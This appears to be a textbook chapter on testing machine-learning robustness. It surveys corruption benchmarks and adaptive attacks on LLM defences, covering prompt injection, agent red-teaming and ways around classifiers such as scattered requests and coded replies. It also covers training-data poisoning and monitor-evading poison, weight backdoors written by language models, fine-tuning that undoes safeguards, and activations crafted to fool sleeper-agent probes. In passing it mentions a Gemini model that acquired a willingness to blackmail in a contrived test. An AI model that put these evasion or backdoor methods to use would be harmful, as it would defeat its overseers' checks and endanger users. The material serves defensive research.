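Other benchmarks test robustness to accidental changes in the input, such as those caused by weather or a worn lens. Their designers apply a fixed list of corruptions, such as blur, fog or a change in brightness, to an ordinary test set, usually at five levels of severity. The version for handwritten digits has fifteen kinds of corruption. The result is an average over the list, and nobody searches for the worst case.

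Ordinary networks do much better here than under attack, though still far worse than on clean pictures. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) gives these accuracies for standard networks:

| Photographs | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 53.4% |
| ImageNet-100, with larger pictures | 82.9% | 44.6% |

The same experiments show why a developer should repeat the corruption test after changing a model: a test on clean pictures can miss most of the damage. One compression method lowered the ImageNet-100 network's score by only 1.1 points on clean pictures but by 3.7 points on corrupted ones.

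Corruptions can also occur together. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) points out that a lane-detection model may cope with fog and with motion blur separately but fail when both are present. Testers have to test the combinations because corruptions often do not act independently. If they did, a model with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate corruptions would succeed on about 50% of pictures with all three. Three corruptions with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, make 216 combinations. Arif and colleagues ran only the tests with one or two corruptions and trained a second model to predict the rest. Its predictions of overall robustness were off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs.

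Language models face similar accidental changes to their inputs, such as misspellings, swapped words, paraphrases and changes of layout. These can affect test results as well as how the product behaves in use. Song and colleagues warn that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple aspects of the experiment's design. A developer who asks each question in only one wording can't tell how much the score depends on that wording.

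An experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much format alone can matter. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. When the researchers broke the same questions into scattered pieces and had the model disguise its answers, accuracy fell to 49% with one format and 32.3% with another. These formats came from attempts to evade safeguards and made the model do extra work, so they show a much larger effect than a typing error would have. But a person who had put the pieces back together would have given the same answers.

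### Twelve defences for language models

Gradient search works less well on text because a prompt consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. Attackers therefore often search by trial and error. A person or program tries a prompt, checks the system's response, and then varies the more promising attempts.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences in this way. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, and others aim to stop prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in a web page or message that an assistant reads while working for someone else. The developers had mostly tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs that took no account of the defence, and most had reported near-zero attack success rates.

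Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each defence from four families: gradient search, reinforcement learning (in which a language model learns from experience to write better attacks), evolutionary search, and attacks written by people. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
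| Extra instructions that remind the model of its task or of the rules | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector that screens text | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

The method in the second row resembles adversarial training but lacks its most important part, which is generating new attacks against the current network throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues did. The developers instead trained their models on attacks collected in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that only training on attacks generated throughout the process has given image models meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

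Knowing how the defence worked helped the attackers. One of the hidden checks, MELON, runs the assistant a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions as in the first run. A search that did not account for this check succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search program a full description of the check, the success rate rose to 95%.

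They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. The comparison favours the participants, since a case counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Even so, a developer relying on the automated search would have judged almost a third of those cases safe.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail at all. The attackers' success rates are therefore weak evidence of how much harder a defence makes an attack. The researchers accept that detectors are useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

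### A public competition to attack agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a month-long competition to find out how often attacks on agents succeed. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for \$171,800 by trying to make agents built on 22 leading models break stated rules. The agents worked with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, such as a medical assistant with access to patient records. AI judges assessed each attempt first, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the appeals.

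The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model broke rules repeatedly. Direct requests succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in material that the agent read. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% for direct requests and 36.8% for hidden instructions.

An attacker who fails can usually try again. At a success rate of 5.7%, an attacker with 100 sessions would have a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once if the sessions were independent. Zou and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts by replaying a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 attempts, most models did so in nearly all of them.

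Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages describe early 2025, but the replays suggest a more lasting pattern, that models often share weaknesses. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others, and models from the same developer tended to fail in similar ways. This is further reason to doubt that a second model can be relied on to catch the first one's failures.

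### Classifiers that screen prompts and replies

A developer can also add classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found two ways around this design. Attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless text so that the first classifier didn't flag it. They also had the model answer in coded language, which the second classifier didn't flag because it didn't receive the prompt that explained the code. Glukhov and colleagues had described the same weakness in theory. The remedy was an "exchange classifier" that checks the reply together with the prompt.

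Paid testers attacked each design with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
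| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap exchange classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The vulnerability counts are small, so the difference between the designs could be due to chance. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the old design, the attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 226,000 queries, and would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time. Attackers also learn as they go, so their queries are not a random sample, and the rate per query is only a rough guide.

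No paid participant found a strategy that made the two-stage design in the last row give fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find one, but it took considerable effort and automated tools.

The final system adds probes, which are very small classifiers that take the main model's activations as input. They add almost no computation, because the main model has already computed those activations. Ball and colleagues proved a limit on filters much weaker than the model they protect. Probes may help with this limit, because they can use the stronger model's own processing of a disguised request. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a strategy that made the system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Replies with half that detail had counted as harmful in the earlier tests, so partial successes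 could still matter.

These results mean little without the rate of false refusals. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic without acting on its flags, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The first version had refused 0.38%. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals could be somewhat lower. The final system also uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

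### When an attack finds nothing

An unsuccessful attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one, which proves that a failure exists. Salvatore and colleagues point out that measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure, because a stronger attack may cause the model to misclassify pictures that it classified correctly under earlier attacks.

Two good attacks can succeed on different cases. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two methods that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. On CIFAR-10 models, with 10,000 steps or queries per picture, the new method broke 455 cases that the older one missed, and the older one broke 263 that the new one missed. A tester who had run only the new method would have recorded those 263 cases as robust.

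The time spent searching for attacks matters as much as the method. Against Anthropic's first design, attackers needed an average of 27 hours to find a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Attackers found only one such strategy against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours, so a shorter test would have missed it.

A report of a failed attack should therefore state what the attackers knew, how long they tried and what tools they had. Running the same attack on an unprotected model also helps. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works. If it succeeds there within minutes but fails against the defence for months, the defence has at least made that kind of attack harder. Nasr and colleagues hold that the strongest evidence experiments can give for a defence is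 that a serious attempt to break it failed.

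## Experiments with tampered models

An attacker who can change a model's training data or weights can add new weaknesses to it, instead of having to find existing ones by sending inputs. Researchers have tampered with their own models to learn how much access this takes, and have often needed to change very little.

### How much poisoned text is enough

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker poisoning this text controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Larger models therefore looked safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need more poisoned documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

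Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on far more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places. A poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This behaviour is fairly harmless and easy to measure.

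The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If all the training documents were the same length as the poisoned ones, someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

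The same pattern appeared when a model was fine-tuned to learn a more dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. How often the trigger worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Developers train a commercial assistant further after training it on web text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive that further training, so their results don't show that 250 web pages can backdoor such an assistant. In one experiment, extra training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. More complicated behaviours may also require more poisoned documents. But developers can no longer assume that a very large training set will dilute poisoned documents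 enough to make them harmless.

### Poison that passes inspection

Nobody can read billions of documents, so developers use automated monitors to screen training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor at Anthropic. They instructed a Claude model to write training data that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned (harmful in ways its developers did not intend). Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

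The rules of this adaptive attack favoured the attacker, because Claude could practise against the monitor, while an outsider would probably have to guess how it works. The monitor was similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production, but Anthropic also has other defences. Still, a developer can't treat data as harmless just because it passed a screen of this kind.

Screening can also fail because the effect of an example depends on what else is in the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) with a digit classifier and a backdoor much like the white square described earlier. They took a network that already read digits well and fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they then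 put the patch on test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network read only 9.8% of them as 7.

Next, they added 9,000 ordinary pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with correct labels and no patch. The share rose to 60.5%, while the network classified at most 0.3% of unpatched test pictures as 7. Adding clean data made the backdoor about six times as effective on these digits. Adding as many pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had no such effect.

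The likely reason is that the poisoned pictures are ambiguous. A network can fit them by learning that the patch means 7, or by learning that the digits 0 to 4 count as 7. The clean pictures rule out the second explanation, so the network relies more on the patch. A tester who tried the patch on the digits 0 to 4 would have found the backdoor either way, because the network nearly always classified those patched digits as 7.

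Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models, including one case in which the poison was not visible in the training data. They told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. None of the lists contained a German word. The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data written by a model with the same starting weights.

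They describe the effect with a simple regression model. The fraction of the trait that the trained model shows when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 3\%$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 76%, but adding unrelated ones ($q = 0$) leaves it at 3%. The formula doesn't cover everything, because one model learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data at all.

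Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, but their training sets always contained plenty of ordinary text without the trigger, which already provided a contrast with the poisoned text. Together, the experiments suggest that developers should test a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on the batch mixed with similar clean data, because training on the batch alone could make it look harmless. Clarke and colleagues used only small models and poison they had built themselves, and they did not test pretraining.

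Filtering training data can also fail to remove unwanted traits when there is no attacker. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined such traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. The model had acquired them through fine-tuning on answers written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. The remaining examples evidently still taught the trait, and Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data were responsible.

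### Flipped bits and edited weights

Someone who can write to a model's memory or its weights file can tamper with the model without touching its training data. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit number in a form of scientific notation, with eight bits for the exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 multiplies it by $2^{128}$, to about $3.4 \times 10^{36}$. One weight that large can swamp everything else the network computes. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong and colleagues studied 19 image classifiers and found that most had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit removed over 90% of the model's accuracy.

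Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits the damage from bit flips, since no flip can then move a weight outside a fixed range, but it doesn't remove the problem. Rakin, He and Fan, in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), used gradients to choose which bits to flip in a compressed model that classifies photographs. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. As with perturbed pictures, tests with random faults are almost no guide to the effect of chosen ones.

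A backdoor is harder to notice than a classifier that gets nearly everything wrong. The same three researchers later used bit flips to plant one in *TBT* (2020). Flipping 84 of 88 million bits made a CIFAR-10 classifier assign 92% of test photographs to one chosen class when the trigger was present. The attack has demanding requirements, since the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the weights and a way to flip particular bits in a running machine.

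Editing a weights file is easier than flipping bits in a running machine, but the attacker still has to know which numbers to change. Working that out used to take specialised methods. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (November 2026), Wang, Lu and Li tested whether general-purpose language models could do it. They gave five models the weights of a small network and a plain-English description of the backdoor to add. The models received no examples from the task and could not run the network or compute its gradients.

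OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three networks. In each case the trigger worked on every test input that carried it.

| Target network | Weights changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 6 | 94.99% | 94.99% |
| Photograph classifier | 83,407 (0.75%) | 91.96% | 90.53% |
| Small language model that sorts news articles | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79% | 94.50% |

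The other four editors all succeeded on the digit classifier, and three succeeded on the photograph classifier, but none succeeded on the language model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed fewer weights in the photograph classifier than Astra did, but its edits lowered the network's accuracy to 69.47%, which an ordinary accuracy test would have detected. Astra's six changes to the digit classifier would have passed any accuracy test, though comparing the file with a trusted copy would have revealed them.

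Wang and colleagues examined only the edited models they got back and did not keep full records of repeated attempts, so they can't estimate how often a request would succeed. The models they targeted were also tiny by current standards. Planting a backdoor by hand used to require expertise, but a person without that expertise can now ask for one if the network is small and they have write access to it.

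### Why a little fine-tuning undoes safeguards

A text assistant acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when the developer trains it on enormous amounts of text. The developer then trains it to refuse certain requests. This later training mainly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves most of that knowledge in place. An attacker who fine-tunes the model therefore doesn't need to teach it anything new about the dangerous subject. Undoing the refusals takes far fewer examples than teaching chemistry or biology would. In a 2023 experiment, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove GPT-3.5's safeguards.

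Some developers try to go further and make the model forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. If the knowledge were really gone, a few examples could not bring it back. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether knowledge could be recovered after eight unlearning methods. They applied each method to an 8-billion-weight Llama model to remove biological knowledge with dangerous uses, then tried to recover it with eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model's activations or weights, for example by fine-tuning it or deleting its less important weights.

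The experiments measured the result with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column shows the quality of the model's conversation, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Unlearning method | Test score after unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
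| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering brought the model with representation rerouting almost back to its original score, although the method looks almost completely successful when tested with prompts alone. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 gradient steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. For six of the eight methods, one step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

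Unlearning had very likely hidden the model's knowledge of the biology, and fine-tuning made it accessible again. Some of the fine-tuning examples came from biology papers, but it is hard to believe that a single step on 64 short texts taught the model the biology afresh.

### Tampering as a test

Tampering is a direct threat when an attacker has a model's weights, either because the developer published them or because someone stole them. A company that sells access to its model and lets customers fine-tune it faces a milder version of this threat. Che and colleagues argue that tampering is also useful to developers who face none of these threats, because it can reveal weaknesses that prompting alone misses. They compare testing a model this way to designing a building for several times the load it will carry.

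There is some logic behind this. Let $h(\theta, x)$ be how harmful the model's output is, and let $T(\theta)$, the weights an attacker could reach, include the original ones. Then

$$\max_{\theta' \in T(\theta),\; x'} h(\theta', x') \;\ge\; \max_{x'} h(\theta, x'),$$

because an attacker who can change both the weights and the prompt can always choose to leave the weights alone. A perfect tampering attack would therefore give an upper limit on what any prompt could achieve. A real attack searches only part of the left-hand side, so its result might fall below the right-hand side. Whether it does so in practice is a matter for experiment.

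Che and colleagues made 65 unlearned models, saving versions at several stages of training, and compared the attacks on all of them. For 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. They then tested an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the researchers building the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

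Tampering can also help predict which models are more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Models that revealed more knowledge after mild tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to reveal more under prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks on each model to predict how successful the worst of the other prompt attacks would be. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when some involved tampering. The gain was modest, but tampering attacks also took less computation than the leading prompt attacks.

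The evidence is narrow because all 65 models came from one Llama model and many were versions of each other. Five of the 65 were exceptions, so the fine-tuning result is not a guaranteed limit. With nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues again found that fine-tuning usually beat prompts, but nine were too few to show a reliable correlation.

The test can also be too harsh. No prompt attack got the model with representation rerouting above 28%, so the 66% it reached after tampering may greatly overstate the danger if its developer keeps the weights secret. The higher figure is a reason to keep looking for a better prompt attack and not to publish the weights.

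### Twenty-one open models

Hossain and colleagues ran a broader comparison, testing nine attacks on 21 publicly downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the most harmful result that left the model's general abilities largely intact. Trying many settings matters because a defence can appear to work when the attacker has merely picked poor ones.

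An automated grader scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its reply was. Every model, including the defended ones, scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

The most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt. It produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it used LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. Changing the activations while the model ran did less harm to models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models somewhat more willing to help with dangerous requests, so a company that adapts a model should repeat the safety tests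 afterwards.

The ranking of models was less clear. Qwen models with the developer's later training resisted tampering a little better than those without it, but the reverse was true for Llama models. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller trial with LoRA, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. The undefended models of 7 or 8 billion weights all ended up between 0.86 and 0.90 in the worst case, so a developer gains little tamper resistance by choosing one of them over another.

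### Training a model to resist

Several groups have tried to build tamper resistance into the weights. TAR, the last method in the table of unlearning results, applies adversarial training to weights instead of pictures. During training, the program repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so the safeguards would survive that attack.

TAR is the only method that held up at all well against the attacks by Che and colleagues. Only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks recovered more than 10 percentage points of biological knowledge. But the model's conversation score of 0.12 means that it could barely write fluent text. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a version that TAR's inventors had trained to refuse harmful requests. Its worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama model's, but its accuracy on a test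 of knowledge and reasoning fell from about 45% to 18%. Most of the fall came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven such defences and applied each to three models. Four of the defences barely changed the average harm score of the two models that already had safety training when those models were maliciously fine-tuned. Two others ruined the general abilities of the Llama models and still failed to keep the models safe.

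Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, of the kind the inventors of these methods had often assumed. It was limited to at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. Against this attacker, a defence called Booster, with carefully tuned settings, cut the harm score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Without those limits, neither of the two defences they tuned kept the score below 0.82 on any model.

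A company that fine-tunes its model for customers can enforce such limits because it controls the number of steps and can inspect the data, but nobody can enforce them on a person who has downloaded the weights. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences hold for only several hundred, according to a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues.

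### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning works by uncovering hidden knowledge, a developer could keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents on biology with dangerous uses from the pretraining data and trained language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biological text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood. They showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

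That is the most promising result so far for openly published weights, and it makes sense because the attacker now has to teach the model the dangerous knowledge. The defence fails if the attacker can supply that knowledge another way. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a search tool fetched it. An attacker with enough good biological text and computing power could presumably also train the knowledge into the model. The long resistance figures come from the defence's inventors, and outside testers have lowered such figures before.

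This kind of filtering also works only against some dangers, such as specialised facts that appear in recognisable documents. It can't keep out a willingness to deceive or insult people, because a model might pick that up almost anywhere. The traits that Engels and Nanda failed to filter out were of this sort. The developer also has to decide what to remove before starting an expensive training run. In *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI listed safeguards built in by filtering among the work shown at its July meeting.

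### Looking for a hidden trigger

Tamper resistance doesn't help a customer who receives a model that already has a backdoor. The customer needs to find the backdoor without knowing the trigger, and one method tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible answer, a program uses gradients to search for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that answer whatever the picture shows. In a clean digit classifier, every answer should require a large patch. If a few white pixels in one corner are enough for 7 while all the other answers need far more, the classifier may have a backdoor that makes it answer 7.

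*Neural Cleanse* (2019) introduced this approach and used it to detect backdoors with small triggers in several image classifiers. The method assumes that the attacker used one compact trigger that works on nearly every picture. A large or faint trigger spread over the whole picture may not stand out. The digital-signature backdoor described earlier has no common trigger, because each picture needs its own signature. The search is also harder for text assistants, because they have no short list of possible answers to check and a trigger could be any phrase, topic or date.

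Another approach examines the model's activations with a probe. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested this on models that the researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, such as a prompt stating that the year was 2024. They built the probe from the difference in activations when the model answered yes or no to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time, although the researchers had not used the trigger to build the probe.

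Such a probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so it could raise an alarm when an attacker uses the backdoor but won't find the backdoor beforehand unless a tester happens to try the trigger. The researchers also planted these backdoors themselves, using a method that may have left an unusually clear trace in the activations.

An attacker who knows about a probe can work around it. Bailey and colleagues, in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), searched for inputs that would jailbreak a model while keeping its activations looking harmless. Against probes that had caught every harmful request, their attacks often reduced the detection rate to zero while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time. The researchers had full access to the model and could compute gradients through the probe. A poisoner who can also influence training can train the model so that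 its activations look normal even when the backdoor is active.

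## Choosing test inputs and estimating rare failures

Testers who can't try every input have to pick a few thousand and draw conclusions about the rest. They can pick inputs that expose as many different faults as possible, or inputs that match what the system will receive in use. Only a sample that matches use can directly estimate the failure rate in use, but it may not contain any failures if they are rare.

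### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose the parcel depot wants to test its digit classifier under ten conditions, such as blur, tilt and faint ink, each of which can be absent, mild or severe. There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, so testing each one on 5,000 pictures would take almost 300 million runs.

Software testers often settle for covering every pair, so that for any two conditions, all nine combinations of their levels appear somewhere in the tests. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, which makes 405 pairs of levels, but each test covers 45 of these at once. Here is a way to cover them all with 27 tests. Number the levels 0, 1 and 2, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each take the values 0, 1 and 2. For each of the 27 choices, set the ten conditions to

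$$a,\; b,\; c,\; a+b,\; a+2b,\; a+c,\; a+2c,\; b+c,\; b+2c,\; a+b+c,$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 3. With $a=1$, $b=2$ and $c=0$, for example, the levels are 1, 2, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 0. No expression in the list is a multiple of another, so every pair of levels occurs in exactly three tests.

The number of tests saved by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination grows quickly with the number of conditions. Bryce, Lei and colleagues give the example of 20 conditions with five settings each, which have about 95 trillion combinations but need as few as 45 tests to cover every pair.

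Testing combinations of a few inputs works well for ordinary software because a few conditions are enough to trigger most faults. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures, and two values together caused another 30%. Almost 90% involved three values or fewer. According to NIST, covering every combination of six inputs is enough to find all the errors in most software packages.

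Neural networks fit this pattern less well. A faulty program usually fails whenever the triggering combination occurs, whereas a classifier may misclassify some faint, blurred digits but not others. The tester therefore has to run a whole set of images under each combination, and the result is a percentage. Three conditions together may also cause errors that testing them in pairs would not reveal.

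TestifAI, Arif and colleagues' method for predicting the effect of combined corruptions, tries to fill this gap. It tests only combinations of at most two corruptions. With six levels per corruption, that is 91 of the 216 possible combinations for three corruptions and 171 of the 1,296 for four. It makes its predictions with a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Training the forest on these simpler combinations gave better predictions than training it on the same number of combinations picked at random.

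The predictions were less reliable when all three corruptions were at level 3 or above. The forest had not been trained on any direct examples of these combinations, and its estimate of average accuracy was off by up to 10.9 percentage points. Some severe combinations also make a picture unrecognisable, so a wrong answer isn't a fault. Arif and colleagues filter out such pictures with an image-quality score, but someone has to choose the cut-off. The method doesn't apply to gradient attacks, which have no meaningful list of severity levels.

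### Checking one output against another

When nobody knows the right answer, a tester can use metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs. In the earlier example, a perturbed picture should get the same answer as the original, but other relations require the output to change. If a text assistant rewrites a recipe for four people to serve eight, it should double every quantity. Even if nobody knows an applicant's correct credit score, a tester can raise the applicant's income, leave everything else alone, and check that the score doesn't fall.

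If the relation fails, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, provided the relation should hold. Turning a picture upside down, for example, usually preserves what it shows, but it turns a 6 into a 9. A pass proves less, since a credit model that gives everyone the same score would pass the income test.

Metamorphic testing can produce thousands of extra cases without new labels, but these cases have the same gaps as the original data. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects that such tests often start from the developer's own training data and so can't reveal bias in that data. For example, if the depot's pictures all show the neat handwriting of one firm's clerks, blurring and tilting the pictures won't test how the system handles other people's handwriting.

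### Counting active neurons

Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. Programmers often use code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. This is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost the same lines run for every picture. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons, the network's individual units, instead:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons whose output exceeds } t \text{ on at least one test input}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

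All 10,000 MNIST test pictures together reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage on three digit classifiers, whereas *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%. The choice of threshold $t$ and of network probably explains much of the difference. A tester can raise the score by lowering the threshold, which is a serious weakness in a measure of test quality. The same paper also reports further failures found after coverage was complete.

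One finer measure, described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), splits each neuron's range on the training data into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts how often the tests push neurons beyond that range. High scores on these measures are harder to achieve, but they still aren't good evidence of robustness, as the title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suggests. Arif and colleagues add that raising coverage doesn't necessarily uncover more errors and often produces unnatural inputs.

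One reason is that a network's answer depends on which neurons are active together. In a network with 300 ReLU units, two pictures could together switch on every unit and give 100% coverage, but this would test only two of the $2^{300}$ on-off combinations. Low coverage is still a useful sign that the tests did not activate part of the network.

### Drawing tests in proportion to use

None of these methods takes account of how often each input occurs. Wiesbrock shows why this matters with a system that tells dogs from cats, which a company sells in Germany with a promise of 90% accuracy. The system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on randomly chosen photographs is

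$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 85\% + \tfrac{4}{7} \times 95\% \approx 90.7\%.$$

Even if both testers labelled every picture correctly, one of them would reject a system that performs as promised. The depot's 27 tests have the same problem, because a third of them involve severe blur, even if it affects only one parcel in a thousand.

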